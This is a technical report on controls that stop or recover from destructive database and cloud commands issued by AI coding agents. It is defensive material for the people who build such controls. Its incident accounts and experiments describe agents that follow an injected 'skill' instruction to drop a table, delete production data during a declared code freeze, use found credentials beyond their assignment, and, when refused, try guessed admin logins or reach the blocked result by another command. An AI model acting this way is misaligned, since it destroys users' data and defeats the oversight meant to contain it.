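# Preventive and detective controls for database and infrastructure commands issued by automated agents

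## Preventive, detective and corrective controls

An automated agent is software that chooses and issues commands itself. It is usually driven by a large language model. A person describes the task, the model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the output. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Developers give agents access to databases and cloud accounts because repairing a failed deployment or altering a table is hard without it. The same access lets an agent issue destructive commands, which delete or overwrite data or infrastructure. `DROP TABLE` removes a database table and every row in it. An `UPDATE` with no condition overwrites a column in every row. `terraform destroy` deletes the servers, networks and databases that a team manages through the tool Terraform.

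An organisation can block an agent's harmful command before it runs, or let it run, detect the damage and restore the earlier state. Letting commands run avoids many interruptions for the agent and its supervisors, but whether it is safe depends on details of timing and storage that vary between systems. The terms for discussing these details come from auditing.

### The three kinds of control

Auditors in the United States examine a public company's financial controls under *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. *AS 2201* defines preventive controls as those meant to prevent errors or fraud, and detective controls as those meant to find errors or fraud that has already occurred. The board adds that effective control often combines the two.

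For computer systems, the IIA's *IT Change Management, 3rd Edition*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, comes closer to the matter. The institute describes preventive controls as those that deny a change unless someone has met certain conditions, such as obtaining authorisation. Detective controls monitor completed changes for undesirable ones and for unintended outcomes. Corrective controls are actions, settled in advance, that follow when staff find a particular condition after a change. (The IIA's *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* (2026) has since superseded that guide.)

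Corrective controls are the most loosely defined of the three types. The PCAOB defines only preventive and detective controls. McGraw Hill's *Key Terms*, the glossary of an auditing textbook, defines a corrective control as one that remedies problems detective controls have discovered. Shared Assessments' *Corrective Control* (2021) reproduces a wider definition used by US bank examiners, a technique that lessens the impact of an adverse event. The IIA's examples are reviews after a change and the use of change records to diagnose faults, neither of which would restore deleted data. For a lost database, the useful definition comes from an older trade article in Datamation, in which corrective controls restore a system to its expected state, with backup configuration files and disk images as examples.

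A control is preventive or detective depending on when it acts, so the same tool can serve as either. According to ISO27001security, a site about the international security standard ISO/IEC 27002, the standard tags each of its 93 controls with one or more of the labels preventive, detective and corrective, based on the stage of an incident at which the control acts. Monitoring software is preventive if it cuts an agent's connection before a `DROP TABLE` reaches the database, and detective if it raises an alarm after a table has vanished.

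None of these controls offers certainty. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes internal control as providing "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance", because people make mistakes, they sometimes collude or override the rules, and cost limits what a company will build. A fair comparison of prevention with detection and recovery therefore assumes that both sometimes fail.

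### Why detection always needs recovery

A log of database commands can show that an account ran `DROP TABLE customers` at 14:00, but it does not contain the deleted data. A proposal to use detective instead of preventive controls therefore only makes sense if it also includes a corrective control. Risk managers treat this pairing as a matter of definition. The University of Exeter's *Risk and control types* notes that a detective control requires follow-up by corrective ones.

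Detection alone is less adequate for database commands than for financial reporting. The PCAOB's test for financial controls is whether they prevent or detect a misstatement "on a timely basis". An accountant who finds a wrong entry before the company publishes its accounts can usually correct it, because the invoice or bank statement behind it still exists. A dropped table, however, may have been the only copy of its contents, and then even instant detection comes too late. The organisation has to make another copy beforehand and keep it somewhere the same command cannot reach.

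### Change management

Most companies have a procedure for risky commands that predates agents, called change management. It sets out how an IT department requests, reviews, approves, runs and verifies changes to its live ("production") systems. The IIA's sample process has ten steps. Staff identify the need for a change and write a request with a test plan and a rollback plan, which describes how to return to the previous state if the change fails. They justify the change to the business, get the requester's approval, and take it to a change advisory board of business and IT leaders. Once the change is authorised, they schedule it, test it outside production, implement it, and check whether it worked. If it did not, they roll it back. Then they close the request.

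All three kinds of control appear in this sequence. Authorisation is preventive, as is segregation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change does not also approve it. The Center for Audit Quality supports this rule because two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave, and because two people are less likely to make the same mistake. The detective control is that staff monitor production for changes and compare them with the list of approvals. The rollback is corrective. Where an organisation cannot separate the duties, the IIA asks for detective or monitoring controls instead, a form of what auditors call a compensating control.

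The IIA's list of change types includes "bot-driven" changes, in which a tool promotes software from one environment to another with no further human action. This category fits agents poorly. A deployment tool repeats steps that a person wrote and could review in advance, but an agent composes its commands during the task, so there may be no command to review at the time of approval.

### One command from decision to restoration

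*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a demonstration staged by the security company Eve Security. A developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to implement the fix in a ticket from Linear, a tool for tracking engineering work. The agent also loads a "skill", a small file of instructions for a routine job, which contains an instruction to drop a table. A few tool calls later, the agent drops the production table `insurance_claims`. The demonstration shows how an agent can come to run a destructive command, but not how often this happens, because Eve Security built the trap itself and used the article to recommend security software that sits between agents and databases.

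The model inside the agent writes a `DROP TABLE` command based on the ticket, the skill file and the developer's request. No data has changed yet. The command then goes to the database server with a credential, and the server checks whether the credential's account is allowed to drop the table. In the demonstration, it is. This check is the last point at which refusing the command wastes only the agent's time.

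Next the server runs the command, and every application that reads the table begins to fail. The deletion becomes final when nobody can cancel it any longer. For an ordinary `DROP TABLE`, this happens when the database commits the command, often immediately. For other kinds of deletion, some cloud providers delay this point by keeping the data for hours or days, a period this report calls the hold window. Then somebody notices the harm. The detection time is the time from the harmful change until a person or system able to act knows about it. Finally, an engineer restores the table from a copy.

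| Stage | Controls that act there | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides on the command | None that binds; instructions in the prompt have influence only | None |
| The system checks the command | Permissions, command filters, deletion locks, plan review, human approval | Preventive |
| The command runs | Logging of the command and the account | Detective |
| The effect becomes final | Hold window, during which someone can cancel the deletion | Corrective |
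| Someone notices the harm | Log review, alarms, state comparison | Detective |
| An engineer restores the data | Backups, point-in-time recovery | Corrective |

Detection can come before or after a deletion becomes final. If someone notices the harm before then, an engineer can cancel the deletion and lose almost nothing. If they notice it afterwards, recovery depends on backups. A 48-hour hold is ample for a table that a website reads every second, but of little use for an archive that accountants open once a quarter.

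### How much loss, and for how long

Two limits define how much data loss and downtime an organisation will tolerate in that last stage. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest span of recent writes it accepts losing in a restore, and the recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time it accepts for service to return. These definitions follow Amazon Web Services' *REL13-BP01 Define recovery objectives for downtime and data loss*, which describes the RPO as the maximum acceptable time since the last recovery point. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses slightly different terms. Its *RPO* entry defines a point in time to which the organisation must recover its data, and its *RTO* entry concerns how long components can stay in the recovery phase before the organisation's mission suffers.

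The difference matters when damage goes unnoticed. Suppose a company backs up its database at 02:00 each night. An agent drops a table at 14:00, an employee notices at 16:30, and an engineer restores the table by 18:00. If the nightly backup is the only copy, the company loses twelve hours of writes to that table. If the company also logs every change, the engineer can replay the log up to 13:59 and lose about a minute of writes. AWS counts the RTO from the interruption of service, which gives four hours. A count of the recovery phase alone could start at 16:30 and give an hour and a half. Only the AWS count includes detection time, so it suits commands whose harm nobody sees at first.

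Both figures are targets that a business chooses, and it still needs backups to meet an RPO of, say, five minutes. The targets cover more than floods and fires. AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* includes human attack and error among the events they apply to, and a mistaken command by an agent belongs in the same class.

How much there is to restore depends on the blast radius, which is everything that one command or credential can damage. A credential's blast radius is usually far larger than that of any single command issued with it. The standard way to shrink the blast radius is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. One definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry covers users "or processes acting on behalf of users", which includes agents.

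### Why an instruction in a prompt enforces nothing

People who work with agents often write rules into the prompt, such as "code freeze, change nothing" or "never touch production". These rules become part of the model's input, along with the task, the files it has opened and the output of earlier commands, and they make some commands less likely. But if the model still produces a `DROP TABLE`, the database server receives the command and a credential but not the rule, and nothing between the model and the data checks the command against the rule.

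Other text can also outweigh the rule. Migdal points out that in the Eve Security demonstration, the skill file entered the agent's context with the same level of trust as the developer's own request. An agent given a careful prohibition may later open a ticket, a web page or a third-party file that contains a contrary instruction. The rule can also fail without an attacker. In 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze that its user had declared.

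A prompt is not a preventive control by the IIA's definition, because it does not block a change until someone meets a condition. One could argue that a prompt is a written policy for software, and Datamation does list policies and procedures among preventive controls. But the article counts policies only if they are properly designed and people actually follow them, and calls the rest "shelfware". A company can support its claim that employees follow a policy with training, supervision and audits. For an agent, it has at best a record of past obedience on different tasks, with different text in the context.

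Such instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that seldom attempts destructive commands leaves fewer for the other controls to handle. To enforce a freeze, however, an administrator has to revoke the agent's write permission on the database and make sure that the agent cannot reach any other credential that has this permission. The server will then refuse the agent's write commands whatever the prompt contains.

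### How agents differ from human operators

Controls over production systems developed around people. The PCAOB describes internal control as a process that involves "human diligence and compliance", and Migdal observes that most production controls assume a human between the intention and the act. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on behalf of the cloud hosting company Railway, gives the fullest account of what changes when that human is missing. It describes how PocketOS, a Railway customer, lost a production database volume in 2026 when an agent called Railway's deletion interface. The interface carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it, so Railway had a reason to stress the agent's part in the incident. Abdelwahab's observations are specific enough to examine one at a time, but he gives no measurements.

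Abdelwahab reports that agents move faster than people and take more turns. This is a problem for controls that depend on a person reading each command. A reviewer who could follow a colleague's twenty commands in an afternoon cannot keep up with an agent that issues twenty in a minute, and will either slow the agent down or start approving commands without reading them. Network engineers met the same limit long ago. Nobody reviews every packet that crosses a firewall, as Datamation notes, so software inspects the traffic and people see a selection.

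An agent may also use any credential it can reach. The agent in the PocketOS case found an access token in a file on the user's machine, and that token gave access to everything in the account. A human engineer who found the same file would probably have asked what the token was for before using it on an unrelated problem. Least privilege for an agent therefore has to cover the passwords and tokens it can find as well as the account an administrator assigned to it.

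Abdelwahab's third point is that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Nobody had told this agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. He adds that agents often fail to distinguish production from a "staging" copy kept for tests, and that after a mistake they tend to carry on, sometimes making matters worse, where a person would stop and ask for help. People also confuse the two environments, so the difference is one of degree. But if agents do carry on after an error, an alert has to reach someone who can cut off the agent's access, because its next attempt at repair may damage the data an engineer needs for the restore.

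The remaining difference is deterrence, and the evidence for it concerns human staff only. KnowledgeLeader, a resource for auditors, cites an IT Process Institute study in which two controls stood out among high-performing IT departments: monitoring for unauthorised changes, and defined consequences for people who make them intentionally. Together these plausibly prevent some unauthorised changes, since an employee who knows that the company reads the logs and dismisses people for such changes has a reason not to run the command. An agent has no salary or career at stake, and a warning about consequences is only more text in its prompt. Discipline can still influence the people who decide which credentials an agent gets. But a company that replaces a preventive control with a detective one should not expect deterrence to reduce the number of harmful commands the agent itself issues, and must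 rely on noticing the damage in time and having a copy to restore.

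## Permissions, command filters and deletion locks

Revoking a write permission, filtering out certain statements and locking a particular database all stop an agent without anyone having to read its commands. Each applies a rule written in advance, so it works at the agent's speed. The weakness of these rules is that they use little information, and none of it is about what the person using the agent wanted. A permission check uses the identity behind the command and the type of operation, a command filter uses the text of the statement, and a deletion lock uses a setting attached to the object or the tool.

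### How a permission check works

For each command, the database server identifies the operation and its target object, then checks whether the account has a grant that covers both. If it doesn't, the server returns an error and leaves the data unchanged.

Kafka, a system that stores streams of records in named topics, controls access with an access control list (ACL). According to Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs*, each rule in the list allows or denies an account an operation, from a given network address, on every resource whose name matches a pattern. If no rule matches a topic, only super users can access it, but an administrator can change one setting to open such topics to every account. When an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the deny rule takes precedence, according to Oracle's *Configuring Kafka ACLs*.

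### What each database can withhold

An administrator can withhold an operation from an agent only if the database controls it separately from the operations the agent needs. PostgreSQL has separate privileges for `DELETE`, which removes the rows that match a condition, and `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table at once, so an agent can have the first without the second. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that the right to drop a table comes with owning it, cannot be granted or revoked by itself, and is inherited by members of the owning role. Applications often connect as the role that created their tables, so an agent that uses the application's credential can drop those tables, whatever other privileges the administrator has granted or revoked.

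MongoDB stores documents in collections, much as other databases store rows in tables. MongoDB's *Privilege Actions* lists `remove`, `dropCollection` and `dropDatabase` as separate actions, but the usual role for an application, `readWrite`, includes `dropCollection`, according to Huawei Cloud's list of the role's actions. An agent that only needs to edit documents can therefore drop the whole collection, unless an administrator creates a custom role without that action. A custom role can also cover a single collection, whereas the roles in MongoDB's *Built-In Roles* apply to every ordinary collection in a database.

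In Cassandra, a database that spreads its tables over many servers, a custom role cannot let an agent edit a table's rows without also letting it empty the table. Apache Cassandra's *Security* defines a single permission, `MODIFY`, that covers `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `TRUNCATE`. Dropping a table needs a different permission. Vendors can offer narrower permissions, though. DataStax's *Data resources*, which documents a product based on Cassandra, describes a version of `MODIFY` for selected rows that does not allow `TRUNCATE`.

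In Kafka, deleting old records from a topic and deleting the topic itself both require the Delete permission on that topic, so an agent that has to trim records can also delete the topic. Most programs that write to Kafka need to do neither, and the shortcut for setting up their permissions grants only Write, Describe and Create.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) set up restricted agent accounts on eight database systems, mostly following the vendors' advice on least privilege. These accounts show how much damage an agent could still do after an administrator has followed that advice.

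| System | What the restricted account lacks | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, MySQL | `DROP`, `TRUNCATE`, changes to table structure | Delete or overwrite every row |
| ClickHouse | `DROP`, `TRUNCATE`, changes to how long data is kept | Delete or overwrite rows |
| MongoDB | Dropping collections | Delete every document in a collection |
| Cassandra | `DROP` | `TRUNCATE`, and delete or overwrite rows |
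| OpenSearch | Deleting an index (a searchable collection of documents) | Delete or overwrite documents |
| Valkey | Commands that empty a whole database, scripts | Delete individual keys |
| Kafka | Deleting records or topics, changing retention | Write a newer record under an existing key |

SQLite stores a database in a single file and has no user accounts, so an administrator can restrict access only through file permissions and a read-only mode. In the experiment, the restricted accounts protected original records on Kafka and Valkey, where they lacked the commands agents had misused. They made little difference on PostgreSQL and MySQL, where they could still run `DELETE`.

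Permissions also fail when an account has more of them than the administrator believes. In Cassandra, a grant on a keyspace (a group of tables) applies to every table in it, and whoever creates a table automatically receives all permissions on it, including permission to drop it. In Kafka, the ordinary command for listing a topic's rules leaves out any rule written for a name prefix or for all topics, so the administrator has to request a broader search to see every rule that applies. Checking an agent's access means working out everything it can do, or logging in as the agent on a test copy and trying commands.

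The most dangerous permission to give an agent is the right to change permissions. A MongoDB user with the `userAdmin` role can assign itself any privilege on the database, and MongoDB warns that on the admin database the role amounts to superuser access. The Kafka equivalent is the Alter operation on the cluster. An agent with either has no effective limits, even if its list of permissions is short.

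### Separate identities, short-lived credentials and central denials

Many agents work on a staging copy of a system and do not need access to production. The simplest protection is to give each environment its own account, with no rights in the other, and preferably its own server. Tianzhou (2026) reports in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* that before the 2025 deletion, Replit ran previews, tests and production against one database, and that it separated them within days of the incident. Tianzhou writes for Bytebase, which sells software for controlling database changes, but separating environments does not require such software.

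Separate accounts for staging and production can also block a staging command run against production by mistake, which finer permissions on a shared account cannot do. Kaya and colleagues gave their restricted agent rights over both staging and production data. When a script then ran a staging cleanup against production, the server allowed it because the account could delete rows in both places. If the script had used an account limited to staging, the server would have returned an error.

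These controls depend on the agent using its assigned account. In the same experiment, after a refusal, agents often tried to log in under guessed administrator names, and some used a superuser password that the experimenters had left in an application table. The administrator therefore has to disable default administrator passwords and keep other credentials out of every file, table and environment variable that the agent can read.

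Short-lived credentials limit the harm when someone forgets to remove one. Instead of storing a permanent password, the agent's environment requests a token that expires after an hour, for example. An old token that a developer left in a file, like the one the PocketOS agent found, would no longer work. Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes made while the token is valid, and dropping a table takes less than a second. If the agent can renew its token without a person's involvement, the time limit hardly constrains it. To stop an agent in the middle of a task, an administrator should revoke its grants. In Cassandra, revoking grants affects even sessions that are already open.

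A central team can deny an action in a cloud account regardless of anyone's individual permissions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this a service control policy. The team attaches the policy to a group of accounts, such as all those that hold production systems, and AWS checks each request from those accounts against it. If the policy denies the deletion of databases and backups, even an administrator inside a production account gets an error. The policy is managed outside the account, so an agent cannot change it with a credential it finds there.

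Central denials also have gaps. A service control policy does not bind the organisation's management account, so no agent should have credentials for that account. The policy also covers only requests to the cloud provider's interface. Deleting a database server requires such a request, but `DROP TABLE` travels over an ordinary database connection, so AWS never checks it against the policy. An organisation that relies on central denials for infrastructure still needs grants inside each database to limit what agents can do there.

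### Command filters

Permissions cannot distinguish an `UPDATE` of one row from an `UPDATE` of a million, because both are the same operation on the same table. A command filter, which is a program between the agent and the database, sometimes can. It checks each statement against a set of rules and either forwards it or returns an error.

A filter only works if the agent has no other route to the database. Prisma, whose software connects applications to databases, concedes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) that no tool can stop a process that holds the database credentials from opening its own connection. Tianzhou's solution is for the filter to hold the database password, so that the agent never receives it and instead logs in to the filter under its own identity.

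The crudest filters search the text of a statement for patterns. A rule against the words `DROP TABLE` is quick to write, but it also rejects a harmless `INSERT` that stores a customer's complaint containing those words, and it allows any statement that has the same effect but different wording. People can evade pattern filters deliberately, and an agent can get past one unintentionally by trying another approach after an error. Kaya and colleagues tested two pattern-based filters, one of which first cleaned up comments and spacing, and published known ways around both.

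A parser works better because it breaks a statement into its grammatical parts, as the database does before running it. The rule can then refer to the type of statement, the table it affects and whether it has a condition. Tianzhou points out that the Replit agent never typed `DROP TABLE`. It ran a tool called `db:push`, which generated the destructive statements, so a check on the agent's typed command or its network connection would not have revealed them. A parsing filter at the database receives the statements the tool produced. The filter has to support the exact SQL dialect the database uses, and it should reject anything it fails to parse.

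Filters also differ in how they treat commands that are not on their list. A deny list lets them through, including any harmful ones it omits, while an allow list blocks them even when they are legitimate. Permissions already work as allow lists in most databases, which is one reason they are better at stopping unfamiliar commands. Kaya and colleagues' stronger deny list did not cover changing a column to a narrower type, which destroys data. Their restricted accounts blocked this change because they had no right to alter tables.

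Strict allow lists suit agents with narrow jobs. For example, an organisation could let an agent look up an order, mark it as shipped or correct its address through prepared operations that accept only an order number and any new value. The agent would then write no SQL. This restriction makes an agent much less useful for open-ended repair work, where nobody can list the necessary commands beforehand.

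The best-known rule for SQL filters refuses any `UPDATE` or `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause, the part of a statement that limits it to certain rows. This catches a common and very damaging mistake. Prisma 8, the version Madden describes, applies the check to queries that pass through it. In tests on Kaya and colleagues' library of mistakes, their deny list stopped every mass update and the restricted accounts stopped none, although the same people had written both the mistakes and the deny list. But a `WHERE` clause can still match most of the table, for instance when an agent deletes orders "older than" a date and gets the year wrong. A filter could catch this by counting the affected rows. It could run the statement in an open transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo, and roll it back if the count exceeded a limit.

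### Why the statement is not enough

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear last month's test orders from staging, and the agent correctly issues `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2026-09-01'`. If the agent is connected to production instead, the same command deletes real orders. A filter that receives only the command text cannot distinguish these cases, however well it parses the text, because the connection determines which database the command reaches.

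Some database layouts include the environment's name in the statement, as in `prod.orders`. A filter can then identify the environment a command targets, but it still has no information about the agent's task, and sometimes a person has asked for rows to be deleted from `prod.orders`. In Kaya and colleagues' test, a staging cleanup that ran against production got past the restricted accounts, both deny lists and every combination of them.

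Extra information about the target solves part of the problem. Bytebase attaches its rules to an environment, so it can block bulk deletions in production and allow them in staging. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records the version of its schema (the structure of its tables). Every migration, a prepared set of schema changes, specifies the version it starts from and stops before changing anything if the marker doesn't match. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong connection string, but it works only when the databases are at different versions. Staging and production often share a version shortly after a release, and the check would then pass in either.

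Rules could also depend on the task and on what the agent has already done. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) puts such rules in an agent's harness, the program that runs the model's commands. One part of each rule searches the task description for phrases that determine whether the rule applies, and another tracks the agent's actions. In a database recovery task, for example, the harness denies any command that would alter the damaged database until the agent has made a full copy. Once a deployment has passed a test, a different rule denies commands that would reset or delete it.

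On the 14 tasks to which these rules applied, agents completed 17 of 28 attempts with them and 11 without. This gives little evidence about denials, because only two of the rule families deny anything, while the rest insert advice into the agent's context, and the benchmark measured completed tasks rather than prevented damage. A similar rule could in principle check whether a request about staging is being run on a connection to production. It would have to recognise the environment from the wording of the request, and it would apply only to commands that pass through that harness.

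### Deletion locks

A deletion lock is a setting that prevents something from being deleted until someone turns the lock off. It blocks deletions even by accounts that otherwise have permission to make them, so its strength depends on who can turn it off.

Terraform users can add the line `prevent_destroy = true` to the description of a resource such as a database. Terraform calculates a plan before it changes anything, and it then stops with an error if the plan would destroy that resource. This helps prevent accidental deletion, because a seemingly minor change to a database's settings can force Terraform to delete the database and create a new one. But the line is in a text file, and coding agents routinely edit such files. If an agent removes the database's whole description, it removes the lock too. The lock also has no effect on deletion requests sent directly to the cloud provider.

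Deletion protection on a managed database, one that a cloud provider runs for its customers, closes that last gap. The provider stores the setting and, while it is on, refuses any request to delete the server, whether the request comes from Terraform, a script or a web page. In Amazon's service, however, the same request type that gives a database more storage can also turn the protection off. The permission is again too coarse, since an agent allowed to resize a database can also unlock it. The protection also covers only the server as a whole, so anyone with the right grants can still empty the tables inside.

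Elasticsearch, a search engine for documents, has a narrower lock that blocks deleting indices by wildcard, so `DELETE /staging-*` fails and the user has to name each index. Kaya and colleagues note that this has been the default since version 8.0, while the closely related OpenSearch still accepts wildcards. The lock protects users whose pattern matches more than they realised, but it does not stop anyone who intends the deletion. In 13 of the experiment's trials, Elasticsearch refused an agent's wildcard deletion of staging indices. The agents then deleted or emptied the same indices anyway, in 12 cases by name. This did no harm because the tasks had called for a staging cleanup, but it shows that a refusal changes little when the agent has another permitted way to get the same result.

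Tool makers have begun to add locks aimed at agents. Older versions of Prisma had a `migrate reset` command that wiped the database, and error messages sometimes suggested running it. According to Madden, version 6.5 stopped offering resets, and version 6.15 blocks the most destructive commands until a human consents, but only if it detects that an agent issued them. Madden calls such measures insufficient. Other safeguards could be overridden with a flag such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`, which the error message listed. In one case he describes, an agent asked to change one field ended up dropping 87 tables because it followed the tool's hint while its configuration pointed to production.

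Prisma 8 has no reset command. Its `db update` command stops before a change that would destroy data and lists the destructive operations. The `-y` flag accepts only those operations, which is an improvement on an override that accepted any data loss, but an agent can add the flag as easily as a person can.

| Lock | What it refuses | Who can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform's `prevent_destroy` | A plan that destroys the resource | Anyone who can edit the configuration |
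| Deletion protection on a managed database | Deletion of the database server | Anyone who can modify the server's settings |
| Elasticsearch's naming rule | Deletion of indices by wildcard | Anyone who can delete an index by name |
| Prisma 8's `db update` check | Schema changes that destroy data | Anyone who can run the command with `-y` |

Having to switch off deletion protection can give an engineer a chance to check whether this is the right database. An agent whose plan already includes the deletion is likely to treat the refusal as another error to fix. The lock becomes a real barrier when a different identity controls it. For example, a platform team could reserve permission to change deletion protection, or require its own approval for any edit that removes `prevent_destroy`, without restricting the agent's other work.

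A deletion lock has some use even if the agent can remove it, because removing it can trigger an alert. Engineers rarely turn off deletion protection on a production database, so the alert would seldom be false. But the agent could send the deletion request seconds later, leaving almost no time to respond.

### A grant set for an orders table

Consider an agent that maintains the `orders` table of an online shop in PostgreSQL. It looks up orders, enters new ones, updates their status, corrects addresses and removes duplicates. Another role owns the table and the schema `shop` that contains it, and the agent's account, `orders_agent`, is not a member of that role. An administrator sets up its permissions like this:

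```sql
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO orders_agent;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, DELETE ON shop.orders TO orders_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status, shipping_address) ON shop.orders TO orders_agent;
```

The `USAGE` line lets the agent reach objects in the schema. The last line uses a PostgreSQL feature that limits updates to certain columns. The server would treat five possible commands as follows.

| Command | Result | Reason |
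|---|---|---|
| `UPDATE shop.orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 42` | Permits | The agent may update `status` |
| `UPDATE shop.orders SET total = 0 WHERE id = 42` | Refuses | The agent has no grant on `total` |
| `DROP TABLE shop.orders` | Refuses | The agent does not own the table |
| `TRUNCATE shop.orders` | Refuses | The agent lacks the `TRUNCATE` privilege |
| `DELETE FROM shop.orders` | Permits | The agent may delete rows, and no condition limits which |

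The last two commands both empty the table, but the server rejects only one of them. In some of Kaya and colleagues' trials, an agent that could not truncate or drop a table deleted rows from it instead.

The administrator can close this gap by revoking `DELETE` and having the agent mark duplicates with a status such as `void`. A scheduled job under another account then removes the marked orders a week later. The agent could still set every order in the shop to `void` with one `UPDATE` that has no `WHERE` clause, but a parsing filter that requires the clause would reject that command. The administrator could also use PostgreSQL's row-level security to restrict the agent to orders from the last 30 days, so that even an `UPDATE` without a condition would not change older orders.

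These measures barely interfere with the agent's work, and they block the worst single commands. They would still let it mark forty genuine orders from this week as duplicates, because the agent has to be able to mark orders as duplicates.

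## Plan review and approval before execution

When no rule written in advance can separate a harmful change from a legitimate one, a reviewer has to compare the specific change with what the organisation wanted. The reviewer may be a person or another language model, but either needs a description of the change before it is made. Many infrastructure tools can provide one because they calculate a change in full before making it.

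### Plan and apply

In Terraform, the command `terraform plan` calculates and prints a list of changes, and `terraform apply` carries them out. The calculation starts from the configuration, the text files in which a team declares the servers, networks and databases it wants. Terraform compares these with its state, a file that records each resource it manages and that resource's identifier in the cloud account. It also fetches the current settings of each recorded resource from the cloud provider, in case someone has changed them by hand.

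| In the configuration | In the state | What Terraform plans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create the resource |
| Yes | Yes, with different settings | Change it in place, or delete it and create a new one |
| No | Yes | Delete the resource |
| No | No | Nothing, even if the resource exists in the account |

Terraform does not search the account for resources missing from its state, so if the state file is lost, it plans to build a second copy of everything. `terraform destroy` plans to delete every resource in the state. The same command can therefore delete nothing if the state is empty, or all of production if it runs against the production state.

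### Approving one exact plan

By default, `terraform apply` calculates a new plan, prints it and waits for the user to type `yes`. With `-auto-approve`, it applies the new plan without waiting. Suppose a reviewer reads a plan at 10:00 and the agent runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` at 10:30. If the agent has edited the configuration or a colleague has applied another change in between, Terraform carries out a plan that nobody has read.

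To prevent this, the reviewer has to approve a saved plan file. `terraform plan -out=tfplan` creates the file, and `terraform apply tfplan` carries out its actions without calculating new ones. If the state has changed since then, Terraform rejects the file as stale. This check covers the state but not the data inside the resources. A database that was empty when the reviewer approved its deletion may contain customer records an hour later, and Terraform will still accept the plan.

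Saving the plan helps only if the agent has no other way to make the change. In a strict arrangement, the agent proposes a configuration change, and a deployment pipeline (a server that runs fixed steps) produces the plan. After a person approves it, the pipeline applies the saved plan with a credential the agent cannot reach. Planning should run in the pipeline because it reads Terraform's state, which often contains database passwords in plain text. The same arrangement works for schema changes if the migration tool writes out its SQL first and the pipeline runs exactly that script.

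### Policy-as-code on plans

Terraform can export a saved plan in a structured format, which lets a program check it before any person does. Teams call this policy-as-code, since they write the policy as a short program and keep it under version control. The following rule, in the language of the policy tool Open Policy Agent, rejects a plan that would delete a managed Amazon database:

```rego
deny contains msg if {
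  some rc in input.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in rc.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [rc.address])
}
```

A replacement appears in the plan as a deletion and a creation, so the rule catches it too. Replacements are easy to overlook in a long plan, and the new database starts empty. Unlike the `prevent_destroy` line, the rule can sit in a separate repository that the agent cannot edit.

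A policy that checks only for deletions would not stop an agent from first applying a plan that turns off deletion protection or reduces backup retention to zero, because both changes appear as updates. On Amazon's database service, setting retention to zero also deletes the existing automated backups. The policy should reject these updates for production databases. Like `prevent_destroy`, the policy has no effect on changes made outside Terraform.

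### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the course platform's production database on 26 February 2026 while working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He described the incident as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and again in an interview with an incident-management company, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

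Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to give it a separate Terraform setup, but he decided to add it to the course platform's setup because sharing a network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m. he started the deployment from a new laptop. He thought Terraform's state was in shared cloud storage, but it was on his old computer. With an empty state, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He had started the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it began to apply the plan while he was still taking this in. By the time he stopped it, the agent had created some duplicates of the production infrastructure.

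Grigorev then asked the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he says he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he copied an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that this replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the whole course platform.

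Some duplicates were hard to delete individually. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, saying Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it run. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the network, the application servers and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

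He was not worried at first, since Amazon's service made a snapshot every night at 2 a.m. But the snapshots had disappeared along with the database. AWS support later told him that the deletion request had covered them. The event log still listed the last snapshot, but he could not open it.

Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS replied within 40 minutes. At about 12:30 a.m. support confirmed that AWS still held a snapshot that he had not made, had not known about, and could not see. An internal team had to restore it, and finished about 24 hours after the deletion. He then rebuilt the database from the snapshot and found 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers.

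Grigorev blames himself. He turned on deletion protection, moved the state to shared storage and set up backups outside Terraform, with a nightly restore test. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. An agent may generate a plan, but he reads it and runs every command himself. In the interview he says he does not want to give up the time that agents save, and that the agent should never have been able to reach production.

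### What a reviewer has to see

Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, was at the keyboard and saw the command that deleted his database. A second person who saw the same information would probably have let it run too, because the text `terraform destroy` did not show which state file Terraform would use, and the agent's explanation made sense if the state contained only duplicates.

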